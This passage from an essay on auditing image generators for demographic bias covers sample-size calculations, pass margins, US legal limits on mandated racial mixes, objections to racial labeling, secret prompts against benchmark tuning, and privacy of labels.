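Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The factor 7.85 follows from two conventional standards, a 5% chance of a false alarm when the shares are equal and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To tell 4% from 3%, the auditor needs 7.85 × (0.0384 + 0.0291) / 0.0001, or about 5,300 pictures from each source.

A fall from 4% to 3% means that the generator has lost a quarter of its Black faces. The same relative loss is much easier to find in a larger group:

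| Expected share | Share after losing a quarter | Pictures needed from each source |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 350 |
| 14% | 10.5% | 1,400 |
| 4% | 3% | 5,300 |

If someone has already counted the demographic groups in the full training set, an audit needs to sample only the model's output. About 2,800 generated images are enough to distinguish a group's 3% share of the output from its known 4% share of the training set.

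Classification errors further increase the number of pictures needed. A classifier with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-positive rate would turn true shares of 4% and 3% into measured shares of 8.4% and 7.55%. The gap shrinks and the sampling noise grows, so the auditor would need about 16,000 pictures from each source. Correcting the shares afterwards removes the distortion but doesn't restore the lost precision.

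Mucher and colleagues list ten audits, including their own, and nine of them generated 300 pictures or fewer per prompt. With 300 pictures, an auditor can reliably detect when a group that should make up 4% of them has nearly disappeared, but not when its share has halved.

### Deciding when a model passes

Most audits measure how far a model is from an ideal mix without setting an acceptable gap. Smith and colleagues call this "target fairness". They use "threshold fairness" for work that also states how large a gap is acceptable, which they found much less often. They cite a count by Naik and Nushi that comes close to this, in which only 8 of 43 occupations fell within five percentage points of US workforce statistics.

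A margin of five percentage points may suit a comparison of men and women, but it would pass a model that never generated faces from a group that should make up 4% of the total. Scaling the margin to the size of the group, for example by setting it at a quarter of the group's expected share, avoids this problem.

The burden of proof matters as much as the margin. If a model passes whenever the auditor finds no statistically significant difference, the easiest way to pass is to test very few pictures. A better rule would require the whole confidence interval to lie inside the margin. Suppose the margin is 3–5% and the auditor observes exactly 4%. With 1,000 pictures, the interval runs from 2.8% to 5.2%, so the model does not yet pass. With 5,300, it runs from 3.5% to 4.5%, and the model passes. Under this rule, a company that wants to pass has a reason to pay for a large audit.

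### Measurement and targets in US law

Government enforcement of such a margin would face constitutional problems in the United States. In a 2023 case on university admissions, the Supreme Court called racial balancing "patently unconstitutional". Admissions decisions, unlike pictures, concern real people, but Mucher and colleagues point out that forcing a company to draw a fixed racial mix could also amount to compelled speech. Courts allow that only where a rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest.

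Supporters of audits argue that requiring companies to publish measurements is legally much safer than requiring them to assess harm. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a court objected to California making businesses assess whether their content might harm children, because this turned them into censors for the state. In *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton*, a court left in place a requirement that platforms disclose how they use algorithms to provide content. A table of racial shares looks more like the Texas disclosure than the California assessment, since a company can publish it without giving an opinion on whether the mix is harmful.

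This reading is plausible, and Mucher and colleagues say only that audits for public purchasing are "arguably" permitted. None of the cases they rely on concerned an image generator. A rule requiring companies to publish a comparison with the census might also be challenged, because choosing the census as the benchmark implies a view of what the pictures should show.

Public bodies could take the less contentious step of auditing the tools they plan to buy. A school district, for example, could ask for a generator's results on the district's own list of prompts before giving it to pupils. Compulsory testing also has a precedent in New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, which requires annual bias audits of automated tools that employers use to make hiring decisions. But that law covers decisions about real applicants, where harm is easier to show than with pictures.

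### Objections to auditing by race

Sorting faces into four or seven racial categories may strengthen the idea that those categories are natural. Mucher and colleagues accept that race has no scientific definition and that racial categories vary from place to place, but argue that classifying faces to investigate discrimination differs from classifying people to hand out benefits. US courts have long accepted classification for investigating discrimination. In fair-housing enforcement, for example, testers of different races apply for the same home to see whether a landlord treats them differently.

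The reply is persuasive for generated faces, since the label on an invented person doesn't help or harm anyone. But a coarse set of racial categories could still hide a group altogether. Auditors can reduce that risk by reporting how many faces annotators couldn't place and by publishing results under two sets of categories, so that readers can see if a model that looks fair with four categories looks unfair with seven.

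No reference distribution is neutral, because each favours some view of what pictures are for. One response is to let users decide. Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026), in *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, asked 719 Americans about gender in six categories, including CEOs, nurses and thieves. Participants first estimated the real proportions. Each then looked at 11 pictures of ten people from one category, with the number of women ranging from zero to ten, and judged which mix was appropriate. In every category, the average answer was far from an even split and close to what participants believed the real share to be.

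Richter and colleagues caution that users' preferences don't determine what is right. Using those preferences as a standard is also somewhat circular, because people want pictures to match their idea of reality, and the experiment with financial managers suggests that pictures can change that idea. Extending the finding from gender to race would be worse, because a generator would then have to depict thieves as whatever race the public imagines them to be.

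Many useful tests don't need a target demographic mix. An auditor can show that guidance halves the share of Black faces, or that an image-editing model lightens Indian people's skin more than white people's, without deciding what the ideal mix would be. An auditor needs a target only to pass or fail a model on its overall mix.

Once a benchmark is public, a company can tune its model to score better on it without improving the model's performance elsewhere. The Gender Shades follow-up can't rule this out, because it used the same set of faces as the original audit.

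Auditors can publish their method but keep some prompts secret and replace those after each round. If a generator draws 14% Black faces for the published prompts and 5% for new ones of the same kind, the company has tuned it to the published prompts. Varying the kind of prompt also helps, because a rule that rewrites only prompts with job titles would miss the surnames and towns that Mucher and colleagues used. Tuning is harmless, and even welcome, if it improves results for the secret prompts as well as the published ones.

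Racial labels are sensitive personal information, and a company that attaches them to its training photographs creates a file that others could misuse. Auditing generated faces avoids this problem because the labels don't describe real people. Labeling users' uploads is the most worrying case, but an auditor can use photographs of consenting volunteers instead.

The company can audit its training data by labeling a random sample. If a group appears in about 4% of the photographs, a sample of about 5,900 is enough to estimate that share to within half a percentage point, whether the collection contains one million pictures or one billion. The company can then publish the totals and delete the individual labels. It would have to label many more photographs to study how race varies with particular words in the captions, such as words about crime, so the effect on privacy depends on what the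 company wants to learn. Using a sample also doesn't give the company the consent of the people whose pictures it labels.

Gemini put racially diverse figures in historically white scenes because its correction for bias was too blunt, a mistake that a broader audit before launch could have caught. Richter and colleagues note that specific historical prompts have verifiable answers, while a generic request for "a CEO" does not. Auditors should therefore test both kinds of prompt and count errors in both directions, such as adding Black soldiers to an army that had none or removing them from an army that had many.

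Smith and colleagues say that retraining a large model from scratch is often prohibitively expensive, and that curating the data may make the model less capable overall. No regulator could reasonably require full retraining for every release.

Most of the tests described here don't require retraining the model. Researchers can switch off prompt rewriting or change the guidance scale on the finished model, and a developer that has kept copies from different stages of training can count the faces each copy generates to see when a group's share fell. For questions that do need retraining, researchers can use small models. Maluleke and colleagues learned a good deal from generators trained on only 12,000 small photographs. However, a small GAN may not behave like a large commercial diffusion model, so a company that concludes from such a test that its data caused the bias should check this on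 the larger model, for instance by training it further on a more balanced set.
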